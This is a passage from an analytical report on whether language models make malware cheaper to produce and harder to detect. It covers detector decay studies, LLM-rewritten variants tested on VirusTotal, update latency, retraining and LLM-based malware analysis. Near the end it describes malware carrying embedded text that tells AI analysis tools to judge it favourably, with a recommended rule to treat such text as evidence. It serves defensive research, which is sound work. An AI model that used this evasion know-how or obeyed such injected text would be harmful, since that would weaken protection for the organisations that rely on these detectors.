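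Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks* reports that the project took Avery about three months and $1,500 to $1,600 in training costs. His time would cost $125,000 at the $500,000 annual salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed when estimating attack costs. Spread over 1,000 successful variants, training would cost about $1.60 per variant and labour $125.

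Avery's model, Dante-7B, fell short of the 8% success rate in another test. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) compared it with a new system for producing evasive programs, and Dante-7B's code compiled in only 14 of 300 attempts (4.7%). Code that doesn't compile can't evade anything, so the model's success rate could not have exceeded 4.7%. The researchers were comparing Dante-7B with their own system, so they had little reason to get the best results from it. Even so, the gap suggests that a yield measured by a model's developer may be hard for others to reproduce.

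*Mutate to Bypass* also calculates the evasion rates in its comparison only from programs that the systems generated successfully. This is a sensible way to test a detector, but it understates the attacker's costs. If 4.7% of attempts compile and 90% of those get past the detector, the evasion rate is 90%, but the attacker succeeds in only about 4% of attempts. The cost of a variant that gets through is the cost of a working variant divided by the evasion rate. A program that costs 51 cents and evades a detector 10% of the time therefore costs about $5 per success, while if a signature matches every version, no amount of spending produces a success.

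Yuan and Dong recorded the number of requests, the time and the tokens used in each run against commercial products, which is the information needed to calculate the cost of a working variant. They also tried unmodified attack programs from three existing toolkits, which got through in 3 of 18 cases. An attacker would have got those successes without paying for a model, so an estimate of what the model adds should exclude them.

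At least one real attacker has set up a laboratory for this kind of testing. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes how AI agents there helped to build attack tools and try them against EDR products. Sophos, a security company, found the laboratory when an unusual computer in a customer's account set off alerts. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, coordinated the others and set their rules, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026). Sophos concluded that AI had sped up development and testing but people directed the work, so the attacker was paying for skilled labour as well as tokens.

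## How much ground detectors lose, in tests and in real attacks

Cheap variants help an attacker only if detectors miss them. Detectors miss some malware even when the attacker makes no effort to evade them, because malware and ordinary software both change over time, and fewer and fewer new files resemble those in a classifier trained on last year's data. Detector decay is this loss of accuracy in a detector that nobody updates as attacks change. It gives a baseline for judging language models, since deliberate rewriting adds to a loss that would have happened anyway.

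### How shuffled tests hid the decay

In the 2010s, researchers often reported near-perfect scores for malware classifiers. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of this success came from the design of the tests, including some of the team's own tests. The team assembled 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 and kept the share of malware at about 10%, in line with estimates for Android apps in general. They retested two well-known classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on these apps.

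Researchers commonly shuffle all their files, train the classifier on nine-tenths of them and test it on the rest, repeating the process until every file has been tested. Shuffling ignores dates, so a classifier may train on an app from December 2016 and then be tested on one from January 2015. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, so after shuffling, the training files probably include a relative of almost every malicious file in the test. In real use, a detector has no such examples of a family that appeared after its training.

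Pendlebury and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alerts that are real, with recall, the share of malicious files that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Drebin scored an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83 when apps were split at random between training and testing. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

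Pendlebury and colleagues found two other faults in earlier tests. Some researchers had collected their harmless and malicious apps from different years, so a classifier could succeed by recognising an app's age. Others had tested with far too much malware. MaMaDroid's best published F1 score, 0.99, came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, with the training apps older than the test apps, MaMaDroid scored 0.96. A program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on the same test, because its precision would be 90% and its recall 100%.

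### One number for two years

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a score called area under time (AUT), which is essentially the average performance over successive periods. If a test covers N months and f₁ to f_N are the monthly scores, then

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. A perfect detector has an AUT of 1.

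Over 24 months, a deep-learning classifier had an AUT of 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32, although MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three. Drebin outperformed the deep-learning classifier for the first few months, then fell behind it.

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, object that AUT gives a month with few files as much weight as a month with many, and instead weight each period by its share of the files. Suppose a detector scores 0.9 on 10,000 files in one month and 0.3 on 100 files in the next. Its AUT is 0.6, but its weighted score is 0.89. The objection partly applies to the 2018 results, because the last three months of that data contained fewer apps, which contributed to a drop in the scores. But weighting can also hide a collapse that has only just begun, and an attacker who has found a way to evade the detector cares about the latest month. Either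 number is therefore best read alongside the monthly scores.

### Android decays faster than Windows

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) extended the Android study to 259,230 apps over five years and again found that realistic tests could reduce scores by up to 50%. It also examined Windows programs and PDF files, where the drift was smaller.

More recent measurements fit that pattern. *Moirae* (2026) reports how two Android detectors trained on data from 2011 to 2016 performed on later apps. *AsmRAG* (2026) does the same over shorter periods for EMBER, a standard classifier for Windows programs, and ResNeXt+, which treats a program as an image.

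| Detector and measure | Files | First test period | Last test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-Malware, accuracy | Android | 92.5% (2017) | 61.5% (2021) |
| DroidEvolver, F1 | Android | 0.92 (2017) | 0.60 (2021) |
| EMBER, F1 | Windows | 0.948 (June–September 2023) | 0.905 (June–December 2024) |
| ResNeXt+, F1 | Windows | 0.932 (June–September 2023) | 0.898 (June–December 2024) |

Both papers present a new detector that decays less than the ones in the table. AsmRAG, which looks up known malware with similar code, fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. Moirae, which runs each app and monitors its behavior, kept an accuracy of 87–92% throughout. It still missed about 23% of the malicious apps from 2021, because some did nothing harmful during the run. Its comparison with the older detectors may also be unfair. Moirae needed no training on the 2011–2016 apps, and the AI models inside it may have learned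 from material published after 2016, which the older detectors did not have.

Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows detectors on the same files and tested them on files collected five years later. Detectors that used features chosen by security specialists, such as details of a program's structure, generally held up well, while most deep networks excelled only right after deployment. The deep network that did well in 2018 used the same hand-chosen features as Drebin, whereas many of the networks in the newer comparison worked from a program's raw bytes. A detector's decay may therefore depend more on its inputs than on the type of model.

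Drift scores measure how much software changed over a given number of months. If language models let attackers make the same changes sooner, four years of detector decay could happen in less time, but researchers can't tell from a drift score whether this has begun. *LAMDA* (2025) provides data recent enough to look for it. It covers more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, sorted into 1,380 families.

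### Files that every antivirus product missed

Most malware in a drift test was not made to defeat the detector being tested. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains 3.2 million files first uploaded between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Its "challenge set" consists of 6,315 malicious files that none of the products flagged at first, but that five or more unrelated products recognised at least 30 days later.

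Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks of ordinary files and tested it on the next 12. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.5% of the malicious ones, so a few weeks without an update made detection little worse. Its precision, averaged over all levels of recall, fell from 0.997 with ordinary malware to 0.572 with the challenge files.

Part of the drop from 0.997 to 0.572 comes from the change in proportions. The ordinary test had equal numbers of harmless and malicious files, whereas the challenge test had 48 harmless files for each malicious one, which lowers precision even if the detector is no worse. A classifier that guessed at random would score about 0.50 on the ordinary test and 0.02 on the challenge test. The study also measured the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random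 harmless one, which doesn't depend on the proportions. That probability fell from 99.7% to 95.4%, so the classifier got the order wrong about 15 times as often, which is still a serious loss.

The challenge files date from the same 64 weeks as the rest, so age can't explain why they were hard. Novelty alone doesn't seem to explain it either. Joyce and colleagues also tested the classifier on 2,709 files from 75 families absent from its training data, and it scored 0.899 even though harmless files outnumbered malicious ones by 112 to 1. They conclude that the classifier detects new versions of known families well and new families less well. This suggests that, against such a classifier, an attacker with a language model would gain more from a new kind of program than from another version of an old one.

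The challenge set can't show how often evasion succeeds, because the researchers filled the rest of the dataset by weekly quotas. It also leaves out the malicious files that evade detection best, because the researchers labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it even on the later scan. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to let such files through.

### Ten programs and 618 variants

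In *LLMalMorph*, Akil, Li and colleagues had Codestral, an open-weight model that ran on a single graphics card, rewrite parts of the source code of ten Windows malware programs under six general kinds of instruction. A researcher then repaired errors that stopped the programs from compiling. The team uploaded the 618 resulting variants to VirusTotal and recorded the share of antivirus engines that flagged each one.

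The detection rate fell for 449 variants, or 73%. The table shows seven of the ten programs. Its last column gives the share of variants with lower detection that still behaved like the original.

| Program | Lines of code | Engines flagging the original | Engines flagging the variants, on average | Less-detected variants that kept their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 230 | 72% | 41% | 75% |
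| RansomWar | 1,377 | 66% | 50% | 56% |
| Fungus | 2,266 | 74% | 63% | 31% |
| Dexter | 2,661 | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| Babuk | 3,910 | 72% | 70% | 30% |
| HiddenVNC | 4,959 | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Conti | 8,031 | 65% | 64% | 20% |

The largest drop in detection, 31 percentage points, was for a program of only 230 lines. Detection of Conti, a well-known ransomware program, hardly changed, and four out of five of the less-detected variants no longer behaved like the original. Some variants may have looked less suspicious because the model had broken them. The averages include broken variants, so they are not evasion rates, which count only working variants.

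However, the behaviour check may have been too strict. The researchers compared the sequence of requests that each program made to Windows and required a 96% match. A variant that did the same harm by different steps could fail this check, and such variants would cause the most trouble for behavioural detection.

The results for machine-learning classifiers are more striking but rest on less evidence. The researchers tested three classifiers, set to flag only 0.1% of harmless files. Two recognised none of the ten original programs, so variants could not reduce their detection rate. The third recognised four. With the most successful instruction for each of those four programs, between 50% and 91% of variants evaded the classifier, but in 15 of the 24 combinations of program and instruction, none did. The 91% could represent as few as 10 out of 11 variants, and the researchers did not limit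 these percentages to variants that worked.

The researchers also ran MalGuise, an older tool that alters finished programs without a language model, on the four programs that the third classifier had recognised. Engines on VirusTotal flagged MalGuise's version of Fungus slightly less often than Codestral's variants, 62% against 63%. For the other three programs, they flagged Codestral's variants less often, by two to six percentage points. The comparison favours Codestral, since MalGuise's changes were aimed at the classifier and not at antivirus engines. On this evidence, an attacker who already had such a tool would have gained little from Codestral.

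Human repairs took 13.67 hours, or 1.3 minutes per variant. At the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed for a security specialist, and 2,000 working hours a year, repairs cost about $5.50 per variant. That is roughly ten times the recalculated model fee for a complete short program in the Hortea experiment. This understates the cost of a working variant, because the researchers only made the programs compile and did not restore lost functions. Each variant also kept the earlier changes to its program and added one more, so later variants benefited from repairs already made. Codestral is a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably need less help.

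### What a VirusTotal rate leaves out

The detection rate is the share of engines that flag a file, but a company normally relies on only one or two products. With 70 engines, a fall from 83% to 72% means that about eight stopped flagging the file. Only companies that use one of those eight have lost their protection, so the fall shouldn't be read as an 11-point rise in an attacker's chance of getting through. An attacker who knows which product the victim has will care only about whether that product flags the file.

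*LLMalMorph* notes that the engines on VirusTotal rely mainly on signatures and other static analysis. A deployed product adds reputation checks, a sandbox and behavioural detection, so it can catch a variant that evades those engines. A variant that the engines detect can also succeed in a real attack, because the attacker may switch off the product or find a computer without it.

The same file can also have very different detection rates depending on when it is scanned. The researchers scanned each variant three times and averaged the results, which smooths out changes in the number of engines that respond but does not show what the rate would be a month later. The challenge files in EMBER2024 went from no detections to at least five.

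### Twelve files on customers' computers

In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security software company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Unit 42 found only 12 of them on computers that ran the company's endpoint product, which raised alerts for all 12.

Many of the other samples were never meant for an attack. Some were researchers' demonstrations, including ransomware that demanded payment to an address nobody could collect from, and others came from companies testing their own defences. There was also ordinary malware with the name of a popular AI product. Public collections therefore exaggerate how much AI malware criminals use.

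Seven of the 12 files belonged to the FunkSec ransomware family. Several research groups believe its developers wrote it partly with a language model. The seven versions date from one week in January 2025. Unit 42 attributes this pace to AI assistance, although a programmer could also build seven versions in a week without AI. The other five files have looser links to AI. One is a component that Unit 42 included because attackers had distributed it alongside AI-themed bait.

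The most widespread of the 12, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations. It had a valid digital signature, so static checks did not flag it at first. But it looked suspicious because the victims' computers had rarely encountered the company that signed it and its contents appeared to be encrypted. A sandbox then confirmed that it was malicious. Unit 42 reports that it never ran successfully on a protected computer. A VirusTotal detection rate would have captured only the static checks.

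Unit 42 concludes that existing defences still work because AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". The 12 files are weak evidence for such a broad claim. A product that caught only 78% of such malware would still catch 12 out of 12 about one time in 20, and seven of the files came from the same source. The endpoint data also ended in June 2025, more than a year before publication, so it predates the models that now score highest in cyber tests.

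Unit 42's search could also miss variants, because it looked for each sample by its hash and a new variant has a new hash. If an attacker had sent every customer a different version of one of the 405 programs, the search would have found none of them. Most malware files in the study by Li and colleagues had appeared on only one computer, so conventional samples might also have been found rarely. Without a comparison group of conventional malware, the 3% is weak evidence about whether AI makes attacks more successful. The data therefore don't fully support SecurityWeek's headline, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*.

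### A testing lab and a one-person malware project

Sophos discovered a criminal laboratory where attackers were trying to get past deployed products. According to Help Net Security, they seem to have taken ideas from security companies' research blogs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* reports that they tested against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and that the malware itself contained no AI.

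Sophos (2026) calls the tools and techniques familiar but the speed of development and testing "materially different". The case is good evidence that criminals find AI worth using for evasion, but weaker evidence of how often they succeed. A program that evades detection on an attacker's test machine still has to work against a customer's settings, possibly with an analyst watching, and any success the attackers claimed would need confirmation from a real break-in. Testing was also risky for the attackers, since alerts from a test machine led Sophos to them.

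Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes an advanced malware framework that AI wrote almost entirely, probably under one person's direction. Check Point's researchers at first took it for the work of a well-funded team. It runs to 88,000 lines, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), more than ten times the length of the largest program in *LLMalMorph*. It was also a new malware family, the kind that the EMBER2024 classifier was worse at detecting. But the researchers caught VoidLink early in development, and Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) reported in January that nobody had used it in an attack. It therefore gives no evidence of how well a deployed security product would have detected it.

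### Malware that calls a model while it runs

In November 2025 Google reported malware that contacts a language model during an attack, the main exception to Unit 42's claim that AI affects only how code is written. One such program, PromptFlux, prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025). In 2007 Storm's operators changed their file twice as often without a language model, although a model can change the program's structure as well as its outer layer.

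PromptFlux was still far from a working attack. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* reports that it could not break into systems by itself and that Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. Malware that depends on a company's model can stop working if the company cuts off access. It also has to contact the model from the victim's computer, which gives defenders another connection to look for.

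PromptSteal posed as an image generator and asked an open-source model for short Windows commands to collect information. Russian military hackers used it against targets in Ukraine, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), and the Ukrainian government discovered it in July 2025. Because the model generates the commands, they can differ each time, which should hamper signature detection more than behavioural detection. Google called both programs "nascent". Its reports show that such malware exists and that a capable group has tried it, but they don't give the rate at which it evades detection.

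Some malware of this kind barely uses its model. An earlier Unit 42 analysis, as summarised in daily.dev's *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware*, describes a data-stealing program that asked an OpenAI model to name evasion techniques and recorded the answers, but never acted on them.

### Why the tests look worse than the field reports

In tests, language models often get malware past detectors, while security companies report catching the AI malware they find. One reason is that the tests and the reports cover different malware. Researchers target a chosen weakness, often against a single layer of defence. The AI malware that companies find includes demonstrations, clumsy experiments and beginners' work, which are easier to catch. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) observes that more capable developers leave far fewer traces in the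 criminal forums that supply most of the evidence.

The other main reason is that a company can't count the attacks it never notices. Suppose a product catches a share c of malicious files, and the company later learns about a share r of those it missed. The detection rate in its own records will be

c / (c + (1 − c)r).

If the product catches 90% of attacks and the company learns about a fifth of the misses, its records will show a catch rate of 98%. If the product catches only half and the company learns about one miss in 20, they will show 95%. If the company never learns of any misses, they will show 100% whatever the true rate. Check Point Research also points out that AI malware's origin is often invisible in the finished program. The company may therefore not count an attack as AI-related even if it discovers it.

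Commercial interests probably influence the conclusions more than the observations. In its report, Unit 42 lists the Palo Alto Networks products that caught the malware and reassures customers that existing defences are sufficient. Check Point, which also sells security products, writes of a new era in which AI has gone "from assistant to operator", a message that encourages companies to buy new defences. The two companies disagree less on the details. Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, thinks AI-assisted attacks do not yet require companies to redesign their defences but sees the first signs of wider use. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) also finds faster attacks and only limited evidence of entirely new types. Academic researchers have an incentive to report high evasion rates, which attract more attention than failed experiments.

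A fairer count would start with companies that had suffered a theft or a ransom demand, rather than with alerts. Investigators could record how often the malware had got past an up-to-date product, and whether it was a new version of malware the product already recognised. This count would still miss undiscovered thefts, so it would be most reliable for ransomware, whose victims always find out.

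## How detectors adapt and how long it takes

Malware that gets past a security product today may not get past it next week, because defenders update their detectors once they have a copy. An update is more useful if it arrives quickly (low update latency) and catches variants nobody has seen (high update generalisation). Few studies measure either directly, so most of the evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

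### A signature from the first sample

The oldest response starts when a customer's computer or a member of the public sends a suspicious file to a security company. An analyst or a program confirms that the file is malicious, picks out a pattern in it, checks that harmless files don't contain the pattern, and distributes it as a signature. Writing the signature may take minutes, but someone has to notice the file first. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of the networks that distribute malware, warns that VirusTotal can take months or even years to flag a malicious file.

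A simple model shows how latency and generalisation combine. Suppose an attacker releases variants at regular intervals, and m of them go out before the first update arrives. The defender writes an update for every variant, and each update catches any later variant with probability g, independently of the other updates. The average number of variants that get through is then

m + (1 − g) / g.

The first m variants arrive before any detector update. The next one gets through with probability 1 − g, the one after that with probability (1 − g)², and so on. These probabilities add up to (1 − g) / g. The table applies the formula to an attacker who changes the file every 30 minutes, as Storm's operators did.

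| Share of later variants each update catches | Updates take 30 minutes | Updates take 4 hours | Updates take 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 get through | 107 | 147 |
| 10% | 10 | 17 | 57 |
| 50% | 2 | 9 | 49 |
| 100% | 1 | 8 | 48 |

Updating a detector faster helps most when each update catches many later variants. If each update catches only 1% of them, cutting the delay from four hours to 30 minutes barely helps. A broad signature that takes a full day but catches half of the later variants lets fewer through than a narrow one that takes 30 minutes.

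The experiments with model-written malware fall at the two ends of this table. A single signature, derived with access to all the variants, covered the Hortea programs, while in the study by Roedig and colleagues at University College Cork, no update caught the next version. The Cork study's design partly produced this result, because the researchers told the coding tool to write a script that the detector would not flag, and the tool could run the detector to check. An attacker who tests each variant against the current rules will release only the variants those rules miss, however good the rules are.

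*Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise them until no engine flags them. A rule kept on a company's own servers is harder to test against, because the attacker has to send the company a sample to find out whether the rule catches it.

*Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) proposes a test that comes close to measuring generalisation. The tester cuts a detector off from updates for several months, then runs it on files that first appeared during that time. The delay is needed because malware can circulate for more than 100 days before it reaches VirusTotal's feed, so a "new" file from that feed may already be on a vendor's list of known malware. A tester could measure the effect of a single update by freezing the detector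 just before and just after it, then comparing how many later variants of the same attack each version catches.

### Retraining with a few labels a month

Defenders update a classifier with examples instead of a signature. They collect recent files, have analysts label some of them as harmless or malicious, and retrain the classifier. Labels are expensive, so much of the research is about how few are needed.

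In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on a year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They then built a system that each month selects the new apps whose classification is least certain, obtains labels for them, and continues training before it classifies the next month's apps. Over several years of test data, a classifier without updates missed 38% of malicious apps on average. With 200 apps labeled each month, about 5% of a typical month's total, the new system missed 9% and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of harmless apps.

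In one example from the study, the selection step sent an app from an unfamiliar family to the analyst because it scored as highly uncertain, while changed versions of a known family stayed close to other samples from that family and needed no label. The classifier uses features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Many of these would stay the same if a language model rewrote the code, so some rewritten variants might need no new labels.

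*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer system on longer and more difficult data, including the LAMDA collection. The system also learns from unlabelled apps by treating its most confident classifications as labels. The table gives its average F1 score over three test periods.

| Labels a month | Apps from 2013–2018 | Apps from 2020–2021 | Apps from 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
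| None | 0.672 | 0.594 | 0.309 |
| 50 | 0.901 | 0.727 | 0.709 |
| 100 | 0.919 | 0.757 | 0.738 |
| 200 | 0.926 | 0.761 | 0.754 |
| 400 | 0.935 | 0.827 | 0.777 |

Labelling 50 apps a month brought between 57% and 87% of the improvement that labelling 400 brought. The choice of apps mattered even more than the number. On the 2014–2025 apps, labelling 400 randomly chosen apps a month raised the score to only 0.361, about half the score reached with 50 well-chosen ones.

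Recovery was still far from complete. Even with 400 labels a month, the system missed 24% of the malicious apps from 2014–2025 and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. In 2024 the collection contained 47,633 harmless apps and only 794 malicious ones. At those average rates, the system would have raised about 1,100 false alarms that year while catching about 600 malicious apps. When the researchers used a different set of features to describe a sample of the same apps, the system missed 53% of the malicious ones.

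Haque and colleagues also retested Chen and colleagues' system, excluding the apps used for tuning from later retraining. With 400 labels a month, it scored 0.76 on the 2020–2021 apps, compared with the published 0.86. On the 2014–2025 apps, it flagged about 90% of harmless apps as malicious, which would make it useless in practice. Haque and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but they ran each test five times. The gap between their results and the published score shows how much a recovery figure can depend on the test design.

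*SEED* (2026), which compares systems at 50 to 250 labels a month, also found that the learning technique behind the 2023 system tended to do worse on both Windows and Android malware when only part of the training data had labels.

### The wait for a label

An analyst can review about 80 samples a day, according to a figure cited by Haque and colleagues. At that rate, 50 labels take less than a day and 400 take a working week. More than 300,000 new malicious Android apps appear each month, and labelling them all would take about 180 analysts. Before any monthly labelling, the starting model for the 2014–2025 test needed labels for roughly 35,000 apps, which would take one analyst more than 400 days.

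Reviewing eighty files a day allows about six minutes per file, which may be enough to decide whether a typical file is malicious but not to understand an unfamiliar one. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) reports that experts need hours to weeks to work out what a file does. Automatic labels from antivirus products take less effort, but according to the survey, the products' verdicts fluctuate and settle only after several months. Verdicts can also get worse later, because some products stop detecting old malware.

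The experiments leave out most of this delay. Chen and colleagues simulated the analyst with the labels VirusTotal's engines later settled on, and supplied them as soon as the system requested them. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) puts the real delay before a label becomes usable at ten days to more than two years. Ignoring that delay can make a detector look much better than it is. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), measured detection rose from 72% to 91%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, when the training labels included information that nobody had at the time. The published recovery scores are therefore best read as what retraining can achieve when analysts label samples quickly and correctly.

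Computing time is a minor part of the delay. Training once and retraining once on 100,000 apps took the newer system 96 seconds and the older one 39 minutes. A monthly update schedule adds much more, since a variant that appears at a random point in the month precedes the next update by about two weeks on average.

Defenders could retrain detectors whenever malware changes rather than on a fixed schedule. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares the two approaches to test whether the first can match the accuracy of the second with less work. It looks for change in successive batches of 50 files from one malware family. Smaller batches would reveal a change sooner but add noise. A new family with only a handful of known files would not fill one batch, so this method is poorly suited to the start of an attack.

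Training a detector without an analyst would remove the wait, but the detector can reinforce its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues report that this soon happened to DroidEvolver, which trained on its own classifications. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also plant files to mislead a system that labels some of its own data. They use human labels for the hardest cases and the system's own labels only when its confidence is at least 95%.

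### Variants from a different model

A classifier retrained on variants from one language model might learn patterns specific to that model's output instead of the features of the attack. An attacker could then evade the updated classifier by switching models. No published experiment appears to have retrained a detector on one model's variants and tested it on another's. The studies that *MalGEN* (2025) reviews mostly measure how well model-written variants evade existing detectors, not how well the detectors recover.

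A suitable experiment would test the retrained classifier on unseen variants from both models. If it caught 90% of the variants from the model whose code it was trained on and 50% from the other, much of the update would be specific to the first model. The training data would also need harmless programs from the same model, because otherwise the classifier could score well by flagging everything that model writes. The researchers would also have to discard broken variants. In one study that *MalGEN* describes, GPT-3.5 wrote 400 variants and only 211 compiled.

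The available evidence is indirect. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security says that indicators based on prompts tend to stop working when a model is updated. But she also says that the apps in advertising-fraud campaigns still share technical features, even though campaigns now involve hundreds of apps rather than tens. Those features may come from the criminals' own templates and methods, in which case a detector update based on them could keep working after the model changes.

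### Holding back rare files

Defenders can also hold back any rare file until a sandbox or an analyst has examined it. This works before anyone has analysed the variant, so defenders don't have to wait for an update. It covers nearly every variant made for a single victim, because each of those files is new.

Treating every one-off file as suspicious causes false alarms and delays. Li and colleagues found 80 harmless one-off files for each malicious one, so a company that blocked them all would be right only about 1% of the time. Suppose it instead sent them for a closer check that caught 90% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Each group of 81 files would then produce an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 0.8 false ones. These rates are illustrative, but an analyst could cope with that proportion of false alarms. The 80 users with harmless files would still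 have to wait for the check.

Changing the file for each victim makes every copy rare, which attracts a closer check. Attackers can avoid this by sending the same file to many victims, but then a signature from the first victim can protect the rest. Using rarity checks and signatures together therefore takes away part of the advantage of easily produced variants.

### How stable is behaviour?

A behavioural rule takes longer to design than a simple signature, because its author has to identify actions that the attack depends on and harmless programs rarely perform. But one rule may cover many rewritten versions of the attack. The Cork study is the most direct test of this idea with AI-written malware.

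The seven Cork scripts used seven different programs to send the stolen files, but they behaved the same way. Roedig and colleagues wrote two rules for Falco, an open-source tool that raises alerts about suspicious activity, and these rules caught every script. If the rules had existed when the first script appeared, they would have caught all of the other six.

The experiment left little room for the scripts' behaviour to change. The original instructions specified every step of the theft, and each later version had to do the same job. The researchers asked the coding tool to evade the static detector but not the behavioural rules, so it did not need to change what the scripts did. A harder test would repeat the cycle with Falco as the detector to evade.

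The study also didn't measure false alarms, which could be the main drawback. Falco evaluates each event separately and can't apply a rule such as "alert if a program reads this folder and then contacts an outside server". On a company's computers, either event alone would often be harmless, since backup software reads sensitive folders and almost every program connects to something. The researchers linked the two events by hand, which was easy because the events happened within a second of each other.

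An attack could break that link by changing the order of its actions, dividing them among several processes, or waiting between them. The researchers list all three as problems for future work. They suggest adding software to connect related events, but it would have to store more activity for longer, and more harmless events would match by coincidence over a longer period. Cheap devices such as routers and cameras, which this kind of script often targets, may lack the capacity to run it.

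Unit 42 reported alerts for all the FunkSec builds, which is a somewhat encouraging sign about deployed products. But the report doesn't establish whether the company changed its rules during the week the builds appeared, so the result could reflect either good generalisation or quick updates.

### Analysis by language models

Language models could shorten the slowest step, working out what an unfamiliar program does. *The Cost of Understanding*, published by Elastic Security Labs in April 2026, measures the cost of using a model for this. Elastic hid a password in a small program and used an academic tool to disguise the program in various ways. Claude Opus 4.6 had to recover the password by reading the compiled code, without running it.

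The model solved the undisguised version in under two minutes for 43 cents. It solved 8 of the 20 versions that the researchers could evaluate, including about half of those with one or two layers of disguise but none with the heaviest combinations. Successful attempts cost $2.39 on average and failed ones $4.83, so each solved program cost about $9.60 with failures included. The slowest success took 25 minutes, while human experts may need hours to weeks.

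At $9.60, reading a program costs roughly 20 to 40 times the recalculated fee for writing a short variant in the Hortea experiment. The ratio is only a rough guide because the programs were different. A defender may not have to pay to read every variant, since one successful analysis may be enough for a signature or rule that catches many. If it caught 100 later variants, the analysis would cost less than 10 cents for each. Defenders can also often stop once they have decided whether a program is malicious, which is easier than recovering a password.

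The researchers then used the same model to develop three new ways of making the program hard to read, as part of a one-week project. All three ended with the model failing to recover the password:

| Countermeasure | Result of the final version | Cost to the model's user | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not solved | About $10, the spending limit | 56 minutes |
| B | Not solved, even with a hint that something was hidden | $5.20 | 12 minutes |
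| C | Not solved | $8.83 | 46 minutes |

The model had defeated an earlier version of countermeasure C in under 12 minutes for $2.56. After each attempt, the researchers could read the model's reasoning, see what had exposed the program, and fix it. They conclude that any motivated attacker could do the same in a long weekend. For a defender who analyses files in bulk, a failure that uses up the budget is worse than a quick one. Worse still, when the model faced countermeasure B without the hint, it accepted a harmless explanation and stopped analysing the file.

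The programs might still have been detected despite these failures. Elastic Security Labs tested the models only on reading code, and expects some of the advantage to disappear as models gain tools for running the code they analyse. It also believes that a skilled human would have seen through countermeasure B within five minutes. A defender could therefore set a spending limit and send any file whose analysis exceeds it to a sandbox or a person. Kaye's team already requires a person to confirm its AI tools' conclusions before publishing them, which limits the damage from a mistaken analysis but brings back some of the delay.

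To obstruct AI analysis with less effort, some criminals have put text in their malware that tells the model how to judge it. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examined 84 such samples from four malware families for the security group Cisco Talos. The most effective attempts swayed the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Elastic Security Labs had tried something similar against Opus 4.6 without success, so the danger probably depends a good deal on the model and on how the analysis tool presents the file to it.

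Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable to work, so defenders can always find it. Finding it is easiest when attackers copy one another. The same message turned up word for word in nine further scripts from at least four groups over 15 months, and a single signature would have matched all of them. But an attacker could have a language model reword the message for each sample, and a signature for the old wording would then fail. Fetterman recommends that analysis tools treat all text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction, a remedy that doesn't depend on the wording.

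## Setting a threshold that takes variant cost into account

After each defensive update, an attacker has to pay for more variants to find one that still gets through. The cost of finding one depends on how cheaply a model writes working code, how often that code evades a detector, and how many later versions each update catches. A capability threshold could refer to this cost, but none of the six firms' thresholds does, so the calculation below is only an illustration, with one published figure and several assumed ones.

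### The price of the next variant that gets through

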